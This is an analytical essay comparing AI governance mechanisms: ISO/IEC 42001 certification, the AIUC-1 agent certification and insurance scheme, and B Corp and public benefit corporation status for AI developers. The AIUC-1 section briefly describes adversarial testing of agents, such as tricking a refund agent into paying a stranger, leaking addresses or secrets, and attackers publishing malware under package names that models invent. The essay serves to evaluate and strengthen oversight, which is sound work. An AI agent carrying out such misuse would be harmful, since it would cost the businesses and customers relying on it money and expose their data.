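Suppose two certified developers each finish a new model. The first releases it without assessing its risks, which is a clear nonconformity because the standard requires a new risk assessment when a significant change occurs. The second finds that its model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so it adds a filter, records its reasoning, accepts the remaining risk and releases the model. It has met the standard if it followed its own criteria and procedures, even if most outside experts would call the remaining risk unacceptable.

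A frontier developer's own safety policy can be stricter than ISO/IEC 42001. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes two capability thresholds. The company needs sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model rated "High" and before it further develops one rated "Critical". ISO/IEC 42001 sets no capability thresholds and does not require a company to pause development. Google Cloud tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

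ISO/IEC 42001 has some requirements that companies cannot opt out of. Every certified company must assess how its AI could affect people outside the company, make someone responsible for the management system, audit itself and investigate the causes of its failures. A start-up that has never done any of this may have to change a great deal, while a frontier developer with a large safety team probably does most of it already.

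### Could a company weaken its safety policy and keep the certificate?

Under the text of ISO/IEC 42001, a developer could apparently weaken its own safety policy as long as it went through the proper steps. For example, its policy might promise four weeks of outside testing before every release and forbid the release of any model above a certain danger threshold. If a competitor were about to overtake the developer, management might want to cut the testing to one week and abolish the threshold.

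Under ISO/IEC 42001, companies are expected to review their policies. According to the standard's guidance, business strategy and the amount of risk a company is willing to take should inform its AI policy. A developer can change its policy to call for one week of testing if it makes the change "in a planned manner" and reassesses its risks. If the risks now exceed its criteria for what is acceptable, management can loosen the criteria, because it wrote them. Management then approves the remaining risk and updates the documents. At the next surveillance audit, the auditors will find that the developer's testing matches its policy.

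The standard requires a company to continually improve the "suitability, adequacy and effectiveness" of its management system, and an auditor might cite this requirement to object when a developer decides to take more risk. But the standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which a company carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a developer that plans less testing can still be effective. The auditor could argue more easily about "suitability" and "adequacy", which the standard's list of definitions does not include. The auditor could also question the new risk assessment, because the company's method has to produce "consistent, valid and comparable" results. These objections could succeed against a careless or dishonest reassessment, but probably not against a well-documented decision to take more risk.

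The developer would be in more trouble if it left the promise of four weeks in its policy and secretly tested for one, because an auditor who compared the policy with the test records would find a nonconformity. It would also have a problem if a law or a customer's contract required four weeks, because its policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. In that case, the obligation comes from the law or contract, and the audit checks whether the developer meets it.

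The required steps still have some value because they slow the change down, require management's approval and leave a written record that an auditor could read later. The public may not see that record, because the company has to share its policy with outsiders only "as appropriate".

In its announcement, Anthropic says the certificate "builds on" existing work, including its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had recently updated. Anthropic doesn't claim that the auditors enforce that policy.

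A customer that insists on ISO/IEC 42001 can stop a developer from abandoning the certificate, but the developer can keep it and still rewrite the promises that the auditors check.

### Evidence from older management standards

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as older ISO standards for managing quality (ISO 9001) and environmental effects (ISO 14001). ISO 14001 is a particularly useful comparison because it also concerns harm to people outside the company. Management standards like these prescribe internal practices and "do not constrain the quality or nature of business outputs" (King, Lenox and Terlaak, *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, 2005), so a factory can be certified under ISO 14001 and still pollute heavily.

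Certification nevertheless seems to have improved how well American factories obeyed the law. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. On average, the facilities were violating air pollution rules in 11% of the months in 2000 and 2001, or a little under three months out of 24.

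Well-run factories may be more likely to seek certificates, so simply comparing certified and uncertified factories could have been misleading. Potoski and Prakash therefore first estimated how likely each facility was to become certified, based on its size, emissions, past inspections, earlier violations and other factors. They then estimated the effect of certification on violations, adjusting for that likelihood. They found that certified facilities as a group spent less time in violation than they would have without certification. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they report that certified facilities also pollute less on average.

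The result is encouraging because Potoski and Prakash note that ISO 14001 seemed to have no way to punish members who broke its rules, and did not require members to show better compliance. They suggest that outside audits discouraged deliberate violations, while better management prevented violations caused by ignorance. But the estimate depends on whether the model separated the effect of certification from facilities' reasons for seeking it, and only 4% of the facilities were certified.

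These factories also differ from frontier developers because government had already written the air pollution rules and its inspectors enforced them. The study shows that a management standard can help companies follow strict rules set by someone else, but it provides little evidence about what happens when companies write most of the rules themselves.

Certified facilities also vary widely around this average. Researchers who measured how thoroughly facilities implemented ISO 14001 found that the thorough ones performed better environmentally than uncertified facilities. The less thorough ones did not differ significantly from uncertified facilities, and neither did certified facilities as a whole. Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organizations in depth and found a gap between what managers said about ISO 14001 and what their organizations did. The study was too small to show how common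 such gaps are, but it is consistent with the finding about implementation. A customer cannot tell from the certificate alone how thoroughly a company has implemented the standard.

King and colleagues argue that companies use certificates to reassure buyers who cannot observe them directly, especially distant or foreign buyers. They illustrate what such buyers worry about with Ford, which could not see whether its supplier Bridgestone-Firestone was maintaining its quality controls. The controls broke down at one plant during a strike, and the plant produced faulty tyres. An annual audit might miss a lapse like that, and King and colleagues acknowledge that certification does not stop a company from changing its practices afterwards.

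They also compare certificates with university degrees. In Michael Spence's economic model, a degree can show an employer that someone is productive even if they learned nothing at university. This works only if getting a degree takes unproductive people so much more effort that they decide against it. By the same reasoning, ISO/IEC 42001 would distinguish careful AI companies from careless ones only if careless companies found it much harder to obtain. They may not find it very hard, because a company can choose its own scope, criteria and controls. The certificate will also distinguish companies less as more of them get it, and six of the largest technology and AI companies already have it.

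### The allegations against Delve

A certificate is worth even less if nobody did the checking behind it. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that this had happened in audits of customers of Delve, a start-up whose software automates much of the preparation for audits. The allegations concern ISO 27001, the information security standard, and SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on a service company's security and related controls, but not ISO/IEC 42001.

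In *Delve*, the writer DeepDelver alleged that the company Delve hosted web pages listing security measures that customers had never put in place. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver also accused Delve of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Much of the evidence for the allegations came from a publicly accessible spreadsheet that linked to confidential draft reports. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, the analysis covered 494 SOC 2 reports, whose conclusions were allegedly written in advance. Customers reportedly paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages covering several standards, far less than traditional auditors charge.

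These are allegations, and IANS discusses what they would mean "if accurate". DeepDelver, an accuser, also alleges that Delve avoided customers' difficult questions by asking for calls, on which its founders named prominent clients as proof that the company could be trusted. Captain Compliance reports that Delve later left the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, but this doesn't establish whether the allegations are true.

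If the allegations are true, customers who relied on the reports could face liability, since IANS warns that it may fall on companies that used flawed certifications. The case would also show how little a buyer can learn from a certificate alone. Buyers can reduce the risk by checking that the certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 and by asking for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability. ISO/IEC 42006 should also help if accreditation bodies enforce its rules on competence and conflicts of interest.

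### A foundation for stricter checks

Defenders of process standards can reply that ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies the records and routines that any stricter check would need, and was never meant to settle how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a legislature later required developers to test models for their ability to help with cyberattacks, and to hold back any that exceeded a limit. A certified developer would already have someone in charge of risk, a process for testing, records of past incidents and experience with outside auditors, so the legislature would only need to add the test and the limit. A developer without a management system would have to build all of this at once.

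ISO says that certifiers can use ISO/IEC 42006 as part of wider schemes that certify AI products, processes or services. In July 2026, according to CEPA, Europe's standards bodies published their first standard designed to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. It covers how providers of high-risk AI systems manage and document quality control. Once the European Commission formally recognizes the standard, a company that follows it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. The European standard overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 but does not replace it, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 should already have done some of the work.

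Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards gave his company structure for managing AI risks and protecting data, and that rigid laws struggle to keep up with the technology. His company benefits from flexible rules, but he has a point about speed. A fixed list of tests written in 2023 would have missed many of the risks of today's models, but a duty to reassess risks after every significant change still applies to these models.

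The Clean Air Act study supports the view that management systems and strict rules work well together. It does not show that management systems lead to strict rules, since the pollution rules came long before ISO 14001. Legislators might even treat a popular certificate as a reason not to write stricter rules. *Managing a Better Environment* (2000), the Pacific Institute's report on a two-year investigation, judged ISO 14001 an excellent tool if companies applied it conscientiously. But it warned that the standard was not designed as an instrument of public policy and could be counterproductive without transparency and accountability. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness, because a company can keep its risk criteria and its reasons for leaving out controls largely private.

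## AIUC-1: certifying AI agents and insuring them

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for individual AI agents. Outside testers try to trick the agent into mistakes such as refunding a stranger, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can confirm that a company has a process for testing its agent without running such tests. A company whose agent passes can buy insurance against some of the agent's mistakes. The start-up behind the scheme, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors.

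In Goldman's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, argues that companies are retreating from voluntary safety commitments and that top-down regulation is hard to get right. He proposes insurance instead because it gives companies a financial reason to reduce risk. Kvist also predicts a $500 billion market for insuring AI agents by 2030. That is more than a hundred times what Deloitte expects for all AI insurance in 2032, so his forecasts deserve some caution.

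### From choosing an agent to buying a policy

Suppose an online retailer uses one agent to answer customers and issue refunds, and another to schedule deliveries. The retailer first decides which to certify. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop AIUC-1, companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. Here that would be the refund agent, but the retailer could choose the scheduler instead.

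The standard has 51 requirements in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Fifteen cover accountability, such as keeping logs and planning for failures, and only two cover society. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* counts 130 controls under these requirements, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. Which requirements apply depends on what the agent can do, so a voice agent faces some that a text agent does not.

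Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, the first company to buy the insurance, describes the process in four stages. First, a gap assessment compares the agent's safeguards and documents with the standard. The retailer then fixes the gaps. AIUC attacks the agent in the retailer's live system, trying to make it invent facts, leak data or misuse its tools. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence. The process typically takes four to eight weeks.

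The retailer picks its auditor from the firms AIUC has accredited. Schellman (2026), which also certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001, became the first accredited firm in February 2026, and BSI now offers the audit too. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, gained full accreditation in November after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a company that makes AI for customer service. Sensiba says auditors review an agent's production code, configuration and logs. So they can see whether a refund limit exists in the software as well as in a policy document.

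Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate. But AIUC writes in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the auditor's material. AIUC submitted that document in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

The certificate lasts 12 months, but Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that it stays valid only if the agent goes through technical tests at least every three months. This is an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001, whose auditors return once a year, because a company can change an agent's model or instructions in an afternoon. The retailer could still raise its agent's refund limit from $50 to $5,000 the day after a test. It would have to test and approve a significant change internally, but the next outside test might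 be three months away.

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) notes that AIUC has published no procedure for fixing an agent that fails a retest, and no grace period. The retailer might lose its certificate at once or have months to fix the agent, and the threat of a retest is much weaker if it has months. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises customers to ask for evidence from the latest retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*).

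With a certificate, the retailer can apply for insurance. Mindgard describes the policy as a separate purchase, so a company can certify an agent without insuring it.

### What the auditor looks for

Each requirement in the standard comes with a list of "shoulds" and often a list of "mays", which are optional supplementary controls.

Requirement D003, "Restrict unsafe tool calls", matters most for the refund agent. A tool call is an agent's use of other software, such as a payment system. The retailer should limit the agent to approved tools, cap the number or value of its transactions, and log what it does. An auditor would want to see the configuration that blocks other tools, the caps, and the records of past calls. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional, so an agent that issues refunds with no human involved can pass if its other restrictions are good enough. A separate requirement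 to flag high-risk outputs for human review is also optional.

D004 requires outside experts to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. The testers might pose as an angry customer and try to get a refund for an order that never existed, or ask the agent to look up someone else's address. The retailer should keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence, what they tested, what they found and how it responded. Together, D003 and D004 are much more demanding than the comparable parts of ISO/IEC 42001, because an outsider checks whether the restriction works.

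AIUC may revise the standard every quarter. A revision in January 2026 added controls for voice agents, and the release of 15 July 2026 includes two requirements that apply largely to agents that write code.

A008 concerns passwords, access keys and other secrets. A coding agent's maker should scan what users type for secrets, store any the agent needs in a secure place, and keep them out of the code the agent writes. For example, it could scan each new file for anything that looks like an access key and block the file if it finds one. Without such a check, a programmer might publish code containing a key that gives strangers access to a company's database.

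B010 concerns security flaws in the code itself. The maker should steer the agent towards safe ways of querying databases and towards established software for logins, so that the agent doesn't write its own. The maker should also address the risks of third-party software, for instance by having the agent check that a package exists before adding it to a program. Models sometimes make up package names, and an attacker can publish malicious software under a made-up name and wait for someone to install it.

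The title of B010 calls for companies to "promote" secure patterns, which is a weaker demand than preventing insecure ones. The standard also has no outside test devoted to generated code that is comparable to D004, which tests the restrictions in D003. AIUC's general attacks on the agent may reveal some flaws in the code it generates, and a company that lists insecure code among its high-risk outputs would have to let outsiders test for it.

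F002, "Prevent catastrophic misuse", is the requirement closest to the worst risks from frontier models. It covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The only item it marks "should" is a set of test results from the developer of the underlying model. If the refund agent runs on a frontier developer's model, the retailer can submit that developer's own report. Monitoring conversations for signs of weapons development is marked "may". Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains, and F002 fits that description.

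This rule is sensible for a retailer, which has neither the expertise nor the access to test a model for biological risks. But it means AIUC-1 adds little outside checking of these risks, because the retailer's certificate depends on the frontier developer's account of its own model and the rule does not require anyone else to repeat the tests.

### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February, ElevenLabs (2026) announced the first insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Other businesses use the company's platform to build voice agents for jobs such as customer support and sales, and have deployed more than three million of them. ElevenLabs certified its own agents and then bought the policy.

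The testing consisted of 5,835 technical tests across 14 categories of risk, modelled on real failures of AI systems. ElevenLabs says the results confirmed that its agents were robust, but it does not give the number of tests they failed. Even a perfect score would leave some uncertainty. If an agent passes 5,835 independent tests, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar tests is below about

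3 / 5,835 ≈ 0.05%,

which would still allow around 500 failures in a million attempts. Ordinary calls are easier than deliberate attacks, so the rate in daily use might be far lower. On the other hand, a real attacker can keep trying new methods after the testers have gone home.

Certifying a provider does not by itself show that a customer has configured a particular system properly, as AIUC notes in its submission to the Financial Stability Board. A hotel that builds an agent on ElevenLabs's platform, for example, writes its own instructions and connects the agent to its own booking system. The hotel can seek its own certificate, and ElevenLabs says its platform meets up to 75% of the requirements in advance. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its voice agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of its engineers' time on setting up the tests.

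ElevenLabs' example of an insured risk is an agent giving a customer incorrect information. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, describes the policy as covering financial loss from data leakage and from hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. If a voice agent told a caller that a non-refundable ticket was refundable, the policy might pay for the caller's loss. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* adds that the policy covers the actions of agents deployed by ElevenLabs' customers. It is unclear whether those customers can claim on the policy themselves.

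The policy's limit, price, deductible and exclusions are also not public, and the announcement credits "leading insurers" without naming them. ElevenLabs did not disclose whether the policy would end if its agents failed a quarterly test. Ending coverage after a failure would be the most direct way for the insurance to enforce the standard.

If the limit is in line with the rest of the specialty market, it is at most $50 million, or about $17 for each of three million agents. That would easily cover a few isolated mistakes, but not a defect that made every agent misquote prices on the same day.

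### Who has certified an agent

Most of the other companies known to hold the certificate sell software to businesses:

- UiPath certified a group of products, including its Agents and Autopilot, after more than 2,000 tests.
- Fieldguide (2026) certified agents that help accounting firms with audits.
- BlackLine certified a platform for financial operations in November, as Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports.

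Some of these companies also contribute to the scheme. ElevenLabs advises AIUC on the requirements for voice agents and UiPath is a founding technical contributor, so both helped to write a standard they then had to meet. Fieldguide's software supports AIUC-1 audits. Companies that build agents know a lot about how agents fail, so a standard written without them would probably be worse. But they also have a reason to favour requirements they already meet.

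No frontier developer appears to have certified a model or an agent. AIUC-1 applies to agents in use, so a developer could not use it to certify an unreleased model. The developer could certify a finished product such as a coding agent, which A008 and B010 would suit well. Zeltser writes that the clearest reason to get the certificate would be customers asking for it. Frontier developers face less of that pressure because their customers have few alternatives.

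### One company in most of the roles

AIUC does most of the jobs that ISO/IEC 42001 divides among separate organizations.

| Role | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | ISO and the IEC | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Approves the auditors | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Examines the company | A certifier that the company chooses | An auditor that the company chooses |
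| Tests how the AI behaves | Nobody, as part of certification | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | The certifier | AIUC |
| Arranges insurance | Nobody, as part of the scheme | AIUC, with partner insurers |

Zack Korman, a security researcher, has argued that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC gains when more companies get certified, because each is a potential insurance customer. A looser standard, a more lenient auditor or an easier test would each lead to more certified companies. If AIUC makes any of these changes to gain customers, no outside accreditation body can overrule it.

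Zeltser, who cites Korman's argument, points out that companies choose their own auditors, as they do with older certificates. The standard also doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which tools and data are in scope. AIUC did propose a definition in July 2026, but for the Financial Stability Board's glossary.

He compares the scheme to credit ratings. A bank that wants to sell bonds pays an agency to rate them, and a good rating makes the bonds easier to sell. The agency's income therefore comes from the companies it judges. Before the 2008 financial crisis, this arrangement contributed to inflated ratings, and investors who trusted them bought bonds that were much riskier than they looked.

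The comparison is fair in that AIUC's customers, like the banks, want a favourable verdict and can leave if they don't expect one. But it is too harsh, because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its bonds to another, whereas only AIUC issues AIUC-1 certificates. A company can look for a lenient auditor, but it must still take AIUC's own tests. This safeguard would weaken if a competitor started a similar scheme with easier tests.

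AIUC also has ties to Anthropic. Kvist joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first product and sales employee, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC. Neither fact shows that Anthropic influences the standard. The ties would matter most if Anthropic or a rival applied to certify an agent, because AIUC would then be judging an investor's company or its direct competitor. They also matter somewhat under F002, where AIUC accepts model developers' own test results, including Anthropic's.

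AIUC acknowledges some of these concerns. It told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, that certificates should never replace a bank's own judgment, and that relying on a few assurance providers can create false confidence across an industry.

A partnership announced in October 2026 between AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2 reports, could bring more outside scrutiny. The two are offering what they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the review as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. But in early November Sensiba still named AIUC as the body that accredits AIUC-1 auditors, so the partnership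 had not yet transferred that role to another body.

### How much AIUC loses when an agent fails

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify honestly, because AIUC also suffers if it certifies a dangerous agent that causes a loss. Rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated.

The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. Citing media reports, Mindgard says AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, sets the prices and signs up customers on behalf of a partner insurer, which pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one partner. AIUC earns a commission on the premiums, and possibly a further "contingent" commission that depends on how well the partner's policies perform. Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems and its account is second-hand, so the details could be wrong.

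In a hypothetical example, a policy has a premium of $300,000 a year and a limit of $5 million. AIUC receives $45,000 in ordinary commission, plus $15,000 if there is no large claim. One applicant has a careful agent with a 1% chance of causing a $5 million loss in a year, and another has a dangerous agent with a 10% chance.

| | Careful agent | Dangerous agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's expected claims | $50,000 | $500,000 | $450,000 |
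| AIUC's expected commission | $59,850 | $58,500 | $1,350 |

The insurer would lose money on the dangerous agent and would want AIUC to reject it. AIUC would earn almost the same amount from either agent, plus any certification fee. AIUC bears only 0.3% of the extra expected loss, so its commission gives it very little reason to care which agent it certifies.

The figure could be higher, because a contingent commission can depend on all of the insurer's policies. With 100 policies like this one, the extra commissions would total $1.5 million a year. A single large claim might cost AIUC all of that, or none of it if the year had otherwise gone well. AIUC also has nothing at stake in claims when a certified company doesn't buy the insurance.

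AIUC's better argument is that it depends on its partners. An insurer that kept paying for bad agents would have a strong reason to supervise AIUC. It would presumably check AIUC's tests more closely, demand changes or end the partnership, and AIUC could lose its whole insurance business. However, it may take years before there are enough claims to show that the tests were too easy. Rating agencies also had reputations to lose, but they still inflated their ratings.

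AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory liability insurance for frontier developers would work better than letting them choose and pay their certifiers, because insurers would put their own capital behind their risk assessments. By that reasoning, combining certification with insurance is a good idea as long as whoever assesses the risk also pays for mistakes. If Mindgard's account is right, AIUC's partners pay for most of the mistakes, even though AIUC does most of the assessment.

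AIUC could make its reply more convincing by paying a fixed share of every claim. If it paid 10% in the example, it would expect to earn $54,850 from the careful agent and $8,500 from the dangerous one. AIUC may already have such an arrangement with its partners, but the public accounts of the ElevenLabs policy do not mention one.

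## B Corp certification and public benefit status

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, B Corp certification and public benefit status can change the legal duties of a company's directors. A B Corp holds a private certificate from B Lab, a nonprofit that sets social and environmental standards for businesses. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose legal form commits it to some benefit besides its shareholders' profits. *Stakeholder Governance*, a guide from B Lab's Latin American partner Sistema B, counts 54 jurisdictions with laws that provide for this kind of company, including 44 American states. A company can be a B Corp, a PBC, both or neither.

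None of the frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, appears to be a certified B Corp. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs). Among deployers, the insurer Lemonade, which uses AI to sell policies and handle claims, has described itself as both a PBC and a certified B Corp.

### How a company becomes a B Corp

B Lab published new standards in April 2025, after four years of consultation and regular criticism of its requirements, according to Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as ‘complete reimagining’ of certification of businesses* (2025). Under the old standards, a company needed 80 points on B Lab's assessment, so a high score on environmental work could make up for a low score on pay. B Lab UK's *The new B Lab Standards (V2)* explains that the new standards replace points with minimum requirements in seven areas, including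 fair work, human rights and environmental stewardship.

A company seeking B Corp certification first assesses itself and uploads evidence. An auditor from one of two outside firms, To-Cert or SCS Global Services, then interviews staff and examines records. The certificate lasts five years, and some requirements apply only from the third or fifth year. B Lab's *The Full Certification Process* says larger companies will probably have an audit every year, and small ones only at the start and in years three and five.

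Auditors distinguish isolated lapses from "major" failures, such as having no method for setting fair wages. According to B Lab's *What major and minor nonconformities mean for certification status*, the auditor must suspend a company's certificate for up to six months if the company leaves a major failure uncorrected for three months after the auditor's report. The auditor can also revoke the certificate, and B Lab can revoke the licence to use its logo.

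B Lab can change the certification requirements at its sole discretion, according to its *What are Certification Agreements and how to sign them*. This makes the certificate stricter in one respect than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a company write many of the rules that auditors check. A B Corp that dislikes B Lab's rule on wages, for example, must either comply or give up its certification.

### What B Lab asks about AI

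The B Corp standards contain little about AI. Companies with at least 10 workers or $2 million in revenue answer 14 yes-or-no questions about risky practices. One question, listed in B Lab's *Foundation Requirements*, is whether the company distributed a digital product in the past fiscal year that uses AI. A company would answer "yes" for either a recipe app with a chatbot or a frontier model.

Answering "yes" never makes a company ineligible. It can add general requirements on governance, the environment and human rights, and the answer appears on the company's public profile. B Lab's *Managing negative impact through the Foundation Requirement* gives the example of a small company that earns half its revenue from alcohol. The company has to assess whether harm to drinkers' health is one of its most important human rights issues, write a human rights strategy and evaluate how well the strategy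 works. The largest companies must do this anyway, so for them a "yes" may add only a duty to consider the risk in their existing assessments.

A conscientious frontier developer could treat the risk of its model helping someone develop biological weapons as a human rights issue, and an auditor could then ask to see its strategy for addressing that risk. This would still be a much weaker requirement than a rule specifying which tests a model must pass before release.

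B Lab's *Foundation Requirements and Scoping* sets other extra requirements for very large companies. They must have a formal human rights policy, publish their taxes country by country, and disclose their lobbying and political contributions. The lobbying rule could be useful in AI, where developers try to influence the laws that would regulate them.

### Changing the governing documents

A B Corp must also change its articles of incorporation, or the equivalent document, so that directors have to consider workers, customers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. Changing only the bylaws, a company's internal rules, isn't enough. The amendment usually needs a shareholder vote, according to B Lab's *FR2*, a guide to the legal requirement.

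The change to a company's articles can outlast its B Corp certificate. A company that stops paying B Lab's annual fee loses the logo, but its articles stay the same until shareholders vote to amend them, so a new chief executive could not reverse the change alone.

Most small companies must change their governing documents before they receive B Corp certification, but companies with more than $10 million in revenue or 50 full-time employees get a grace period. This period is usually two years where the law offers a benefit corporation form, as in Delaware. A large developer could therefore use the B Corp logo for almost two years and then leave without changing its directors' duties.

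According to B Lab's own guide, only shareholders get the additional rights to hold directors accountable. A worker or a neighbour can benefit from the duty but can't enforce it. B Lab's *The legal requirement for Certified B Corporations* therefore overstates the effect of the change when it claims that companies are kept "legally accountable to all of their stakeholders".

### What Delaware requires of a PBC

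Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The statute doesn't set how much weight each should get.

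Courts have little room to overrule the balance directors choose. A decision satisfies their duty if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A developer's board could read a report on the risks, hear objections, and then cut outside testing from four weeks to one because it concluded that earlier release would speed up medical research. A judge who disagreed would have trouble finding that no sensible person would have approved the cut.

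The same rule protects directors who hold back a profitable model for safety reasons. They can say the law required them to weigh the public's interests, even if the delay costs shareholders billions. Directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion, but they are expected to justify such a decision by its eventual benefit to shareholders. For a board that already wants to be careful, this protection may be the most valuable part of PBC status.

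Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balancing duty. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's stock market listing therefore greatly lowered the threshold. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 2% of the company is worth $40 billion, whereas an activist group could afford $2 million of shares, or about 18,000 at the opening price.

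A shareholder who sued directors for failing to balance profit against other interests would still have a hard case to win, and the directors might not have to pay anything even if they lost. Under the statute, this failure is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. Delaware companies can protect directors from paying damages for most mistakes that don't involve bad faith or disloyalty. Most shareholders also have little reason to sue a company for being too profitable, although an investor with shares across the whole economy might worry about an AI accident that damaged the rest of its portfolio.

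The directors must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. They choose the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The statute doesn't require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

Delaware has made it easier for a company to stop being a PBC. Until July 2020, a company needed the votes of two thirds of its outstanding shares to become a PBC or to stop being one. Delaware then cut this to a majority, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020) reports. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) adds that the state also abolished appraisal rights in these conversions, which had let objecting shareholders demand a court-determined price for their shares. The law firm presents the amendments as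 a way to attract companies to the form, but they removed the same obstacles for companies that want to abandon it. Unless the charter requires more, an owner with a majority of the votes can now decide alone whether the company converts.

### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Both purposes are so broad that directors could cite them to justify releasing a model early or never releasing it.

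Each company also gives a separate body power over its board. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some directors, and Anthropic designed that number to grow to a majority of the board. But the company also said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

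The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them. It held about 26% of the shares when the business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. As part of that restructuring, OpenAI committed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the foundation can also require more safeguards or stop a release.

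OpenAI's commitments are considerably stricter than Delaware's ordinary balancing rule, and state officials have an interest in enforcing them. Their main weakness is that the foundation and the company began with nearly identical boards, so the foundation may be reluctant to overrule the company. The committee can stop a dangerous release, but no fixed threshold requires it to.

The trust and the foundation can make PBC status harder to remove. In Delaware, a board normally has to approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it. If the trust or the foundation has chosen most of the directors, those directors can refuse to propose the change. They can also agree to it, so the protection depends on whom the trustees or the foundation appoint.

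### Two companies that left

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a B Corp in 2012 and listed its shares in 2015. B Lab's rules required it to become a public benefit corporation to keep its certification. In 2017, with a new chief executive and investors pressing for lower costs, Etsy decided not to convert and gave up the certification. At the time, conversion needed approval from the holders of two thirds of its outstanding shares, which is difficult for a listed company to get because many shareholders never vote. The 2020 amendment would have made approval easier, but Etsy's management had also concluded that converting was not worthwhile.

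When Etsy gave up its B Corp certification, B Lab could do little more than withdraw its logo. Etsy's customers evidently didn't value the certification enough to make leaving expensive, and the company's charter contained no public benefit purpose that would still apply after it left. Etsy did continue some environmental work, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from its deliveries.

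At least 930 B Corps had lost or given up their certification by April 2019, according to a thesis by Nguyen, though some of them may have closed or been bought. Some companies leave because they find the certificate too weak. The soap maker Dr. Bronner's, for example, gave up its certificate over B Lab's approval of large multinationals. A&L Goodbody's *Evolving B Corp certification* also describes accusations that B Lab helped companies with poor records look responsible.

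xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows that a benefit purpose in the charter can also disappear quickly. It was founded in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a PBC, and had dropped the status by May 2024. The change attracted little attention until CNBC reported it in August 2025, using state records. Musk was meanwhile suing OpenAI, which he accused of betraying its charitable mission.

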